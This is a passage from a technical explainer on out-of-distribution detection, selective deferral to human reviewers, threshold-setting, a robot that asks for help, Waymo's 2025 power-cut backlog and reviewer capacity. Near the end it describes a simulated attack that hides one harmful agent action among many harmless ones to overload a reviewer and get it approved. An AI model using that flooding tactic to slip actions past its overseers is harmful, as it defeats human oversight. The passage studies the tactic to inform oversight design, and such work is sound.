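Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier measure the wrong thing. A detector is meant to determine whether an input came from a different source than the training data. Detectors that use the classifier's features measure how unusual those features are for a given input, and detectors that use its outputs measure how uncertain the predicted label is. Both measures are often higher for unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in the training ensures this.

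The small network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks shows how a network's features can make a detector fail. It classified about 95% of familiar images correctly, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. As a result, Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, and a better distance formula would hardly have helped.

To find out how often this happens in larger networks, the researchers built an "oracle", a simple linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images and tested on further images from the same two collections. Although the oracle had more information than any real detector gets, it couldn't fully separate ImageNet's 1,000 familiar classes from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from other classes.

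Li and colleagues treat the oracle's shortfall as an error that no feature-based detector can avoid. This claim is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one can't. But a detector that has never seen the unfamiliar images is unlikely to find such a boundary.

Ordinary detectors also do worse than the oracle because they lack information about which features matter. For the transformers tested, this explained nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the best possible result. The useful features differ between collections. On one transformer, using the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. A developer who tunes a detector on the unfamiliar images at hand may therefore make it worse at detecting others.

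Uncertainty about the label can be a misleading sign of novelty, because a classifier can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and the classifier is unsure. In tests by Li and colleagues, scores based on uncertainty distinguished these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three unfamiliar collections, softmax confidence missed 66.5% of unfamiliar images on average.

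The same problem appeared in text. A model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another was right 96.3% of the time on familiar pairs. When it was given pairs written from image captions, detectors based on its outputs missed at least 95% of them, which is no better than guessing. However, the caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so the model may often have labelled them correctly and with high confidence. It therefore isn't clear that missing them would have done any harm.

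### Whether the usual remedies help

Larger models help. Softmax confidence missed 83.2% of ImageNet-OOD images on a small network, ResNet-18, and 56.2% on a very large one, ViT-G/14 DINOv2. But even with the larger network's features, the oracle's AUROC was more than 0.05 below 1, and the best of six detectors did clearly worse than the oracle. Some of the strongest networks in a wider comparison had also been trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, which partly explains their success.

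Li and colleagues object to ensembles in principle because, with unlimited familiar data, the members would settle on the same answers and stop disagreeing, even though unfamiliar images would still exist. In the supporting experiment, detection did get worse as the training data grew. But the experiment used a single network with a range of plausible weights for its last layer, rather than separately trained networks, which may still disagree in ways that help detection at realistic amounts of data.

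Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about example outliers, improved detection of most collections of new classes. It didn't help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on shifted pictures of the familiar classes by more than 10%. A hospital that adopts it to catch strange scans could get a model that is less accurate on images from a new scanner.

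Another remedy is to give the classifier an extra class for everything else. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it couldn't reliably put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines.

### Why generative models can prefer unfamiliar images

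A generative model learns which inputs are likely, rather than how to label them. In principle, a developer could train one on familiar images and flag any new image that it assigns a low probability density, p(x).

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this with Glow, a model that can compute the density exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower figure means the model assigns an image a higher likelihood.

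Each picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so the difference of 1.075 bits per number adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. The model gave a typical picture of a house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the likelihood of a typical picture of the kind it was trained on.

The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, with one trained on faces and tested on house numbers, and with two other kinds of generative model. Reversing the score can't fix the problem, because a model trained on house numbers correctly rated CIFAR-10 photographs as less likely.

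Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect to the averages and variances of the two sets of images and to the shape of the model's density. A simpler case shows how variance can matter. Suppose a familiar input is a list of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest when every number is 0, but a familiar input is practically never close to that, because the squares of its numbers add up to about 3,072. Now suppose unfamiliar inputs have the same mean and half the standard deviation. Their squares add up to about 768, so their log density is higher by about (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152, even though the familiar source would practically never produce them.

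A developer could instead check whether an input is typical, for example whether the squares of its 3,072 numbers add up to roughly the usual total. That would work here, but Li and colleagues point out that the result depends on which property the developer checks. The average of the numbers is close to 0 for both sources, so checking it would not distinguish them.

They also argue that even a perfect estimate of p(x) isn't the right score. The best possible ranking uses the ratio

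p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar).

In their example, familiar inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from the same distribution centred on 2. The familiar density is equally low at −2 and at 2, but a value of −2 almost certainly came from the familiar source. Ranking inputs by the exact familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.855, while ranking them by the ratio of the familiar density to the unfamiliar density gives 0.921. To compute that ratio, a developer has to know how likely each input is under the unfamiliar source, which again requires guessing what unfamiliar inputs will appear.

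### What learning theory rules out and permits

The remaining possibility is an algorithm that learns from familiar data alone and can then detect any unfamiliar input. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied when such an algorithm can exist. They extended their results to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

In their set-up, the algorithm receives n familiar examples and chooses a rule hₙ from a set of available rules H. The risk R(h) is the expected penalty for a rule's mistakes, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable over a collection of possible situations if, in every one of them,

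E[R(hₙ)] − min over h in H of R(h) ≤ ε(n),

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. In other words, enough familiar data must bring the algorithm close to the best available rule, whichever unfamiliar source it later meets.

If every situation is possible, no algorithm can do this for any useful set of rules. The familiar and unfamiliar sources may produce some of the same inputs. The best way to treat those inputs then depends on the unfamiliar source, and the algorithm has no data about that source.

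Even without overlap, the problem remains for many practical sets of rules. For a standard type of neural network, detection is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so the exception is of little practical use.

The theory also includes positive results. If there are only finitely many familiar sources, such as a few known data sets, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar source, a single rule can do nearly as well as possible on that source and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

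Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are somewhat more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They prove that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every familiar one. They agree that a lack of overlap alone isn't enough, even if the amount of data needed is allowed to vary from one situation to another, because a finite sample always leaves gaps and an unfamiliar source could lie in any of them.

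The method accepts an input only if it would be familiar in every situation that fits the data. If a minimum distance τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the method accepts inputs within τ of a training example and flags all others, much like a nearest-neighbour detector. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region.

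Covering that region can take a lot of data. If familiar inputs filled a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 10τ, the developer would need at least 3.9 billion examples to cover it. Real images probably occupy a much thinner part of the feature space, because otherwise nearest-neighbour detectors would hardly work. The developer also must know τ, which is small for near-OOD inputs. It was effectively zero in the network that confused dogs with cats.

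### Detecting novelty or detecting errors

Detectors can still be useful despite these results. Far OOD inputs are often easy to catch, as Rozumnyi and colleagues found with a large modern network. Li and colleagues also found that adding a feature score to an uncertainty score noticeably improved detection on Textures for many networks, though not consistently on the harder collections. If a hospital mainly wants to stop abdominal scans from reaching a model for brain scans, it may not matter that the detector measures something slightly different from unfamiliarity.

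A more fundamental reply is to change the monitor's target from unfamiliar inputs to the model's errors, as Guérin and colleagues advocate. Some of the behaviour that Li and colleagues criticise is then useful. For example, a photograph of five objects isn't unfamiliar, but the classifier may well mislabel it, so it is reasonable to flag it when the classifier is uncertain.

Which detector looks best also depends on whether it is tested on finding unfamiliar images or on finding errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on both in 54 tests, and the rankings differed. A detector called Outside-the-Box, which flags images whose features fall outside the range seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors. It had no clear lead in finding unfamiliar images, so a buyer who looked only at novelty scores might not have chosen it.

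Focusing on errors can also help a developer fit the detector. Developers usually treat every training image as an example of normal, including those that the classifier gets wrong. Leaving the wrong ones out takes almost no extra work and can help slightly. When the researchers did this, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with little change in how many of its flags were correct.

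*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* mentions a definition between the two targets. An input is OOD under this definition if the model can't generalise to it or isn't meant to. A scan from a new machine would then be OOD only if the model handled it badly or the hospital hadn't approved the model for that machine.

Testers who measure errors still have to guess which inputs will turn up. If the test set contains no patients with stroke damage, a detector that would miss every error on such patients won't score any lower for it. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar inputs in error tests, which they say researchers rarely do.

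### When the "unfamiliar" set is familiar

A test can also go wrong when the examples meant to be unfamiliar are not. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector that seemed to fail badly on scanned office documents. Its AUROC was 0.326 for telling memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, from other documents. Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours reached only 0.555 and 0.634.

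The model had trained on memos, and the detector had used those memos as examples of normal documents. The detector correctly treated new memos as familiar, but this lowered its score because the test labeled them unfamiliar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. With the original model, the AUROC was 0.936 when the unfamiliar set was advertisements, a class the model had never seen.

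Balachandran proposes a way to check for this fault without retraining the model. The model has learned to recognise a leaked class, so a simple classifier given the labels can separate that class almost perfectly, while every detector without the labels scores below 0.65. A new class that is just hard to detect is more difficult to separate, even with the labels. On test sets built for the purpose, the check found 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm on 32 clean sets.

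There is no sign that this fault is common. When Balachandran applied the check to 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar collections, it flagged one, a pair that is probably just hard to tell apart. The work comes from a single independent researcher, and many of the test sets shared the same networks and data, so the check's accuracy is less certain than the counts suggest. An AUROC below 0.5 doesn't prove a leak, since generative models produce such scores on images they have never seen. The surest way to find a leak is to search the training data for the class in question.

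Test images labelled "unfamiliar" can also contain familiar objects. Balachandran cites work by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found in 2023 that several popular "unfamiliar" collections for ImageNet included objects from its familiar classes, in some cases in more than half of the images. A good detector accepts those images as familiar, which lowers its score.

### A test procedure

The developer should hold out whole groups rather than random cases. A random split puts scans from the same hospital, machine and month on both sides of the split, so it can't show what happens when any of these changes. A random split of the 2016 mammograms would not have revealed that Google's cut-off was wrong for 2023. The groups to hold out may be categories (such as a type of lesion), sites or the most recent year, depending on what is likely to change.

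A held-out group has to stay out of the model's training, the examples used to fit the detector and the choice of threshold. If a supplier trained the model and won't disclose the training data, the hospital can use its own unpublished scans, preferably ones taken after the training ended. It also helps to use some held-out groups to choose a detector and keep the rest for the final test. Otherwise the developer may choose a detector that happens to suit the test groups, and the oracle experiments suggest that its success won't carry over to other groups.

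The results should appear separately for each group. The table gives invented figures for a model that sorts brain scans into "normal" and "Alzheimer's disease".

| Group | Scans | Flagged | Model's errors | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual hospitals, most recent year | 5,000 | 250 (5%) | 200 | 30 |
| A hospital kept out of training | 500 | 100 (20%) | 60 | 20 |
| Patients with stroke damage | 100 | 30 (30%) | 100 | 30 |
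| Abdominal scans | 100 | 99 (99%) | 100 | 99 |

The detector flags about 50% of scans on average across the three unfamiliar groups, but no single group has a rate close to that. It detects novelty worst at the new hospital, where it flags 20% of scans. But the model is correct on 88% of the scans there, so most of the unflagged ones do no harm. Among the patients with stroke damage, the model is wrong on all 70 unflagged scans. The usual hospitals have the most unflagged errors, 170, and a better novelty detector wouldn't help with most of those.

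Overall, the detector flags 179 of the 460 errors, or 39%. Without the abdominal scans, which are easy to catch and probably very rare in practice, it flags 80 of 360, or 22%. The developer should weight the groups by how often each is likely to occur, and also report the result for the worst group, because those frequencies are guesses. Small groups need larger samples, since with 30 of 100 stroke scans flagged, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%.

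A flag prevents an error only if whoever receives the case gets it right. Let E be the number of flagged errors and G the number of flagged cases that the model had right. If the reviewer corrects a share c of the first and spoils a share s of the second, the number of errors prevented is

cE − sG.

In the example, E is 179 and G is 300. A reviewer who corrects 80% of the errors (c) and spoils 3% of the right answers (s) would reduce the number of errors by about 134. The hospital has to measure c and s on its own reviewers, using flagged cases from each group, because a reviewer who spots stroke damage well may not notice what has changed in scans from another hospital.

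The developer should repeat the test for every new version of the model. A new version makes different errors, so a detector that worked well with the old one may no longer flag the cases that matter.

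## Setting the threshold and routing flagged cases

A novelty score has no effect until somebody chooses a threshold and decides what happens to the cases beyond it. If the threshold flags too many cases, reviewers can't read them all properly, and if it flags too few, unfamiliar cases pass unreviewed. Tests of a detector give the miss rate and false alarm rate at each threshold. Choosing a threshold also requires estimates of the harm from mistakes, the time and money spent on reviews, and the number of reviewers on duty when cases arrive.

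### When a review is worth its cost

The usual starting point is a rule that C. Chow worked out for character-recognition machines in 1957 and developed further in 1970. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs c, and the reviewer is always right. If the model's most likely class has probability p, acting on it costs 1 − p on average, because the model is wrong that often. A review costs c whatever the model's answer. The system should therefore defer when

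1 − p > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c.

If a wrong answer costs a bank £200 and a review costs £10, then c is 0.05 and the bank should review every case with a top probability below 0.95. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c at 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above the threshold of 0.8. The review cost can also vary with the case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). An unusual scan, for example, may well take longer to read.

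When some mistakes are worse than others, the same reasoning gives two thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed cancer has a cost of 100, an unnecessary recall 2 and a review 0.5. If q is the probability of cancer, clearing the woman has an average cost of 100q and recalling her has an average cost of 2(1 − q). Clearing has the lowest average cost when q is below 0.005, and recalling does when q is above 0.75. A reviewer should read everything in between, including a scan that is 99% likely to be normal.

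### Confidence fails on unfamiliar cases

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says exact probabilities are impossible to get in practice. For familiar cases, a developer can get close enough by comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right and adjusting the confidence to match.

That check uses familiar cases, so it doesn't show how well the rule handles unfamiliar ones. The Alzheimer's classifier, for instance, may be 99% sure of one of its two answers for a brain with a tumour. The rule then lets the scan through, even though neither answer can be right. A stricter threshold would catch the scan only if it were above 99%, which would probably send a large share of the ordinary scans to a reviewer too.

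Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule when some cases come from an unfamiliar source. Let r be the ratio P(x | unfamiliar) / P(x | familiar), let a be the cost of deferring a familiar case, and let b be the cost of letting an unfamiliar one through. (Both constants also reflect how common unfamiliar cases are.) The system should defer when

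(1 − a − b)(1 − p) + b × r > a.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, an input that could only be familiar has r = 0, and the system should defer it if p is below 0.83, much as in Chow's rule. Even when p is 0.99 and the first term shrinks to 0.006, the system should defer an input that looks unfamiliar enough to push r above about 0.31.

They also prove that a threshold on confidence alone can be arbitrarily bad. In their example, the known classes are all equally likely for every input. With ten known classes, the top probability is always 0.1, whether the chance that the input belongs to a new class is 1% or 99%, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

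Nobody knows r exactly, so Narasimhan and colleagues either replace it with an existing novelty score or estimate it from a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. An organisation should therefore set its threshold on a weighted sum of two scores, one for doubt about the answer and one for novelty. Choosing the weight partly means guessing how often unfamiliar cases will turn up and how much harm they will do.

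### Counting the reviewer's own errors

Chow's rule uses the same constant c for every case, which assumes that all reviews are equally good. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the model defers whenever its own confidence is low, it passes these cases to a doctor. But the doctor may be even worse at them, and then the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

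Their method, learning to defer, trains the model and the routing together. Let sᵢ be 1 if the system defers case i and 0 if it doesn't. If yᵢ is the right answer, mᵢ the model's, hᵢ the reviewer's, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, training minimises

Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + sᵢ (ℓ(yᵢ, hᵢ) + γ)],

where γ is the cost of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer is equally good at everything, the second bracket is a constant and the method reduces to the fixed-cost version. Otherwise, with a penalty of 1 for each error, the system should defer only when the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than γ. A model that is 70% sure should keep a case on which the reviewer is right 60% of the time. Chow's rule with c = 0.1 would send it to her.

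Madras and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants and of patients. Each reviewer was simulated by a second network with some information that the model lacked, such as whether a defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. To imitate an inconsistent reviewer, the researchers reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. This reviewer was less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two outperformed either alone because the system learned to defer to the reviewer mainly on older defendants. A threshold on the model's score can't do that, since the score doesn't indicate which cases the reviewer handles badly. Real reviewers' errors are unlikely to divide so neatly by a single trait such as age.

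The method has a more basic difficulty with unfamiliar cases. It needs past cases with both the reviewer's answer and the right answer, and a hospital has few or none of these for a kind of scan it has never seen. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that the router must identify in enough detail where the person is better and where the model is, and can't do so if the person relies on information the system doesn't have. This is a problem because such information is probably the most durable advantage people have. For example, a router that has learned that radiologists do better when they have earlier scans still can't learn that a particular woman's earlier scan settles the question.

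Systems trained to defer can also learn to defer the wrong cases. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two such systems with five that defer when an uncertainty score is high. The comparison used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and measured accuracy on the photographs each system kept. This accuracy rises with more deferrals if a system defers the cases it is likely to get wrong. One of the trained systems deferred mostly glaucoma cases, whether or not it would have got them wrong. In both trained systems, a slight change to the cost setting could greatly change the number of deferrals.

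When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the photographs, the system that had deferred mostly glaucoma cases tended to defer cases it had classified correctly. SWAG, the best of the uncertainty methods, still worked with the noise. It compares the answers of ten slightly different versions of one network. Another of the five methods got worse the more it deferred, even without noise. On photographs from a camera absent from the training data, none of the systems classified well enough for a test of deferral to be meaningful. Adjusting a threshold won't fix a model that classifies this poorly, and a clinic with such a camera should not use the model on its photographs.

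The experiment doesn't settle whether learning to defer is a bad idea, because both trained systems used a fixed penalty for each deferral and lacked the data on a reviewer's mistakes that Madras and colleagues added.

### A robot that asks for help

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that keeps every sufficiently plausible answer, using past cases to set the cutoff. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a question. For example, if someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot should ask which one they mean.

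A language model writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then chooses a letter from A to E, and its probabilities for the five letters serve as confidence scores. To set the threshold, the researchers collected 400 example scenarios and labelled the right option in each. They gave each scenario a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the right option.

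For a target of 85%, the method sets q to the 341st smallest of the 400 scores, because 0.85 × 401 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. It acts if exactly one option remains and otherwise asks a person to choose. If q is 0.8, an option must have a probability of at least 0.2 to remain. If the plastic bowl has 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If they have 0.90 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot acts.

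The guarantee holds because, if the new scenario has the same source as the 400 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The right option is in the set if that score is among the lowest 341, which has a probability of 341/401, or just over 85%. This is true even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 400 that the researchers might have drawn, so they used a slightly stricter threshold that works for 99% of such sets. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the step at which the model had least confidence in the right action, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

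In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method, which adds up the model's probabilities without calibrating them, had to ask for help in 81% of trials to match that accuracy. A robot that never asked chose correctly in 62% of trials. The KnowNo robot finished only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee holds only if the robot sees the objects correctly and can carry out its plan. *LBAP* (2024), a follow-up, adds a score for whether an action is feasible.

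When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E, plans were still right 87% of the time, but the robot asked for help in 86% of trials. So a weak model can keep the promised success rate, but people have to help more often. A current model would probably ask much less often than either of these.

KnowNo's weak point in unfamiliar cases is its assumption that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. If the robot moves to a kitchen with a kind of container that the model wrongly classifies as microwave-safe, the model may assign 95% probability to the wrong action. Only one option then remains, so the robot acts without asking. KnowNo is good at detecting ambiguity in familiar kinds of instructions, but this is different from detecting novelty. The 85% target is also an average, so the robot can still meet it if one scenario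 in a hundred belongs to a rare kind and it gets every one of those wrong. Meeting the target also depends on the person answering correctly, which the experiments assumed.

Recalibration takes little work. Labelling the examples took the researchers about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. A team could repeat this after every change to the robot's surroundings, provided someone notices the change.

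### How many reviewers it takes

When unfamiliar cases are rare, even a 5% false alarm rate can mean that most flagged cases are familiar. Suppose a service handles 100,000 cases a day, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and its detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar cases and 5% of the rest. It flags 95 unfamiliar cases and 4,995 familiar ones, so only 1.9% of the 5,090 flagged cases are unfamiliar. At three minutes each, the reviews take about 254 hours, or 32 eight-hour shifts. A reviewer who reads 160 flagged cases in a shift will see about three unfamiliar ones.

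The table compares that day with two others. In one, the service uses a stricter threshold that flags 70% of unfamiliar cases and 1% of ordinary ones. In the other, 5,000 of the day's cases are unfamiliar, perhaps because several clinics have installed a new scanner.

| | Cases flagged | Unfamiliar cases among them | Unfamiliar cases missed | Shifts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 5,090 | 95 (1.9%) | 5 | 32 |
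| Ordinary day, stricter threshold | 1,069 | 70 (6.5%) | 30 | 7 |
| Day with 5,000 unfamiliar cases | 9,500 | 4,750 (50%) | 250 | 59 |

The looser threshold catches 25 more unfamiliar cases than the stricter one and takes 25 more shifts, so each extra catch takes about eight hours of work. The average at the looser threshold is under three hours per catch, which understates the work needed for each extra one. Chow's reasoning applies to the 4,021 additional cases sent for review. Only one in 161 of them is unfamiliar, and the model may have been right about that one anyway. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how much harm the model's mistakes would cause, and they might be worthwhile where a mistake means a missed cancer.

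On the day with 5,000 unfamiliar cases, half the flags are genuine, so the queue is longest when it contains the most cases that matter. If the service hires for the average day and has 32 reviewers, they can read 5,120 cases a day, only 30 more than usual. After one such unusual day, 4,380 cases remain unread, and clearing them at 30 a day takes 146 days. With 40 reviewers, the backlog would be 3,100 cases and would take less than three days to clear.

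### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked, the remote staff fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to make the traffic worse. Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The service resumed a day later, according to the Cyprus Mail.

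CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help Waymo's cars worldwide. With a fleet of more than 2,500, that is roughly one person for every 36 cars. That ratio works when cars run into trouble at different times, but during a power cut hundreds of them needed help with the same problem within a few hours.

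Cars stopped in intersections in 63 reported cases, and some allegedly blocked emergency vehicles. Neither CBS News nor Waymo says how long the stops lasted, and Waymo doesn't say how many requests its cars made. Both figures matter in planning for the next power cut, because a 20-second wait and a 20-minute wait call for different remedies. City officials also couldn't reach Waymo until the mayor phoned personally.

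CBS News reports that 5G service failed along with the power and that the cars lost contact with their base, but Waymo's account doesn't mention a loss of signal and attributes the delays to the backlog. Both accounts could be true in different parts of the city.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith separates three possible causes. The cars may have had no connection, or they may have received advice and rejected it. Or Waymo may have sorted and assigned the requests badly, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. More staff wouldn't help a car without a connection, so the company and its regulators need to know how many cars each cause affected.

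Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of confirmation checks, which it had introduced early on as a precaution and which had worked in smaller power cuts. It is now sending its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and extend its training for first responders.

Waymo has in effect moved its threshold, and this may well be the right decision. If remote workers nearly always approved the car's plan, the checks added delay and little safety. Waymo's account doesn't include the share of confirmations in which the worker changed the plan, which would show whether this was the case.

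### When cases arrive faster than people can answer

An operator's most important choice is probably what the system does while it waits, because this still matters when every other measure fails. Smith argues that a car which keeps moving safely, or brings itself to a safe stop, deserves to be classed as level 4, meaning that it doesn't rely on a person as a fallback. A car that just pauses in a lane of traffic should arguably count as level 3. This default behaviour has to work without a connection and for many cars at once. One taxi parked at the kerb is harmless, but Smith noticed that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free them in a particular order.

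Extra staff could clear a backlog. In the Cyprus Mail article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the staffing example, this would mean having 27 more trained people available at short notice, most of whom would have nothing to review on an ordinary day. An operator could give them other work, but they would then need regular practice at reviewing.

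It may be easier to limit how many unfamiliar cases can arrive together. Cummings and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, both want robotaxi companies to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. A health service can control its surges more than a taxi company can. If it introduces the new scanner at one-tenth of the clinics first, 500 cases a day become unfamiliar instead of 5,000, and the reviews take 34 shifts instead of 59. The service can then test the model on the new images before the other clinics get their scanners. Nobody can introduce a power cut in stages, so for cars the limit has to be on the size of the fleet or on when it operates.

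Reviewers who are overloaded also miss more, and this affects where the threshold should be. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who checks the actions of an AI agent before it carries them out, such as deleting files or deploying software. There were 125 proposed actions, each with a risk score, and the reviewer saw those above a threshold. She was perfectly reliable for the first C reviews and then lost two percentage points with each further one, down to a floor of 20%:

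reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C = 25, sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending her only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that to 42%, because the attention she saved helped her catch more dangerous actions than she missed by skipping the rest. With C = 50, the best policy sent her 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through.

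As the paper acknowledges, this result follows almost directly from the curve that Turan assumed. No human reviewers took part, and the simulated reviewer never recovers after a break. About two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking, far more than in normal use. Even if its assumptions hold, the simulation supports hiring more strongly than adjusting thresholds. Choosing the best threshold cut the share of dangerous actions let through from 57% to 42%, while doubling the reviewer's capacity cut it from 42% to 22%.

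Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one harmful action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent the reviewer 88% of the harmless actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time. When the guard sent her 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

A system could follow each reviewer's actual record instead of assuming a curve. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) use a reviewer's recent results to route cases, so that she gets fewer when she starts making more mistakes. They report better results than earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. But somebody has to find out quickly whether her recent decisions were right. A content moderation team can mix in test items with known answers. A radiology department can do the same with old scans, but it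 may take years to find out whether a decision on a new scan was right.

The last remedy is to send hard cases to a stronger model. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, had a small model carry out tasks on a desktop computer and hand over to Claude Opus 5, a much more expensive one, when it seemed likely to fail. They didn't use the agent's stated confidence, which Lin and colleagues found no more dependable than a count of its steps. They ran the small model on a set of practice tasks and stored its internal signals from the runs that succeeded and the runs that failed. For a new signal h, the score is

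u(h) = d²(h, successes) − d²(h, failures),

where d is the Mahalanobis distance to the average of each group. A high score means that the run looks more like past failures. The system checks it before the task begins and after every action. Once Opus has taken over, the small model goes on watching, and a high score makes Opus think again about its next action.

With the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the combination completed 73.7% of the tasks at 41 cents each. Opus alone completed 72.9% at 51 cents, and the small model alone completed 37.4%. The figures imply 262 tasks, so the combination completed only two more than Opus, and its main benefit was the 19% saving. The system handed over 64% of the tasks. Handing over the same share at random would have given a 61.7% success rate, so the score was clearly useful. However, in the two models with reported results, it predicted failure during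 a run only slightly better than chance (AUROCs of 0.609 and 0.575). Without the small model's monitoring, success fell to 67.9%, below Opus alone.

Wang and colleagues point out that their score estimates whether the small model will fail, not whether handing the task over will help. If both models fail at the same tasks, escalation adds cost without improving the results. A router needs what Lin and colleagues call the "intervention advantage", the difference that stepping in at that moment would make to the outcome.

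The score also measures novelty poorly. A task unlike anything in the practice set may be very far from both the successes and the failures, and the difference between two large distances could be high or low for reasons that have little to do with the task. An organisation that wants unfamiliar tasks to reach the stronger model should therefore add a separate novelty score, such as the distance to the nearer of the two groups.

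A stronger model can handle thousands of extra cases at once, which no team of reviewers can do, so it suits a surge of hard cases where no person has to be accountable for the decision. It wouldn't have helped a taxi that had lost its connection, unless the model ran in the car. When the law gives a loan applicant the right to a human decision, the model can prepare the file, but the applicant still has to wait for a member of staff to decide.

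## Keeping reviewers able to notice and decide

Sending a case to a reviewer helps only if she examines it properly. Her attention may lapse, she may accept the machine's answer too readily, or she may have lost the skill to judge a hard case. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

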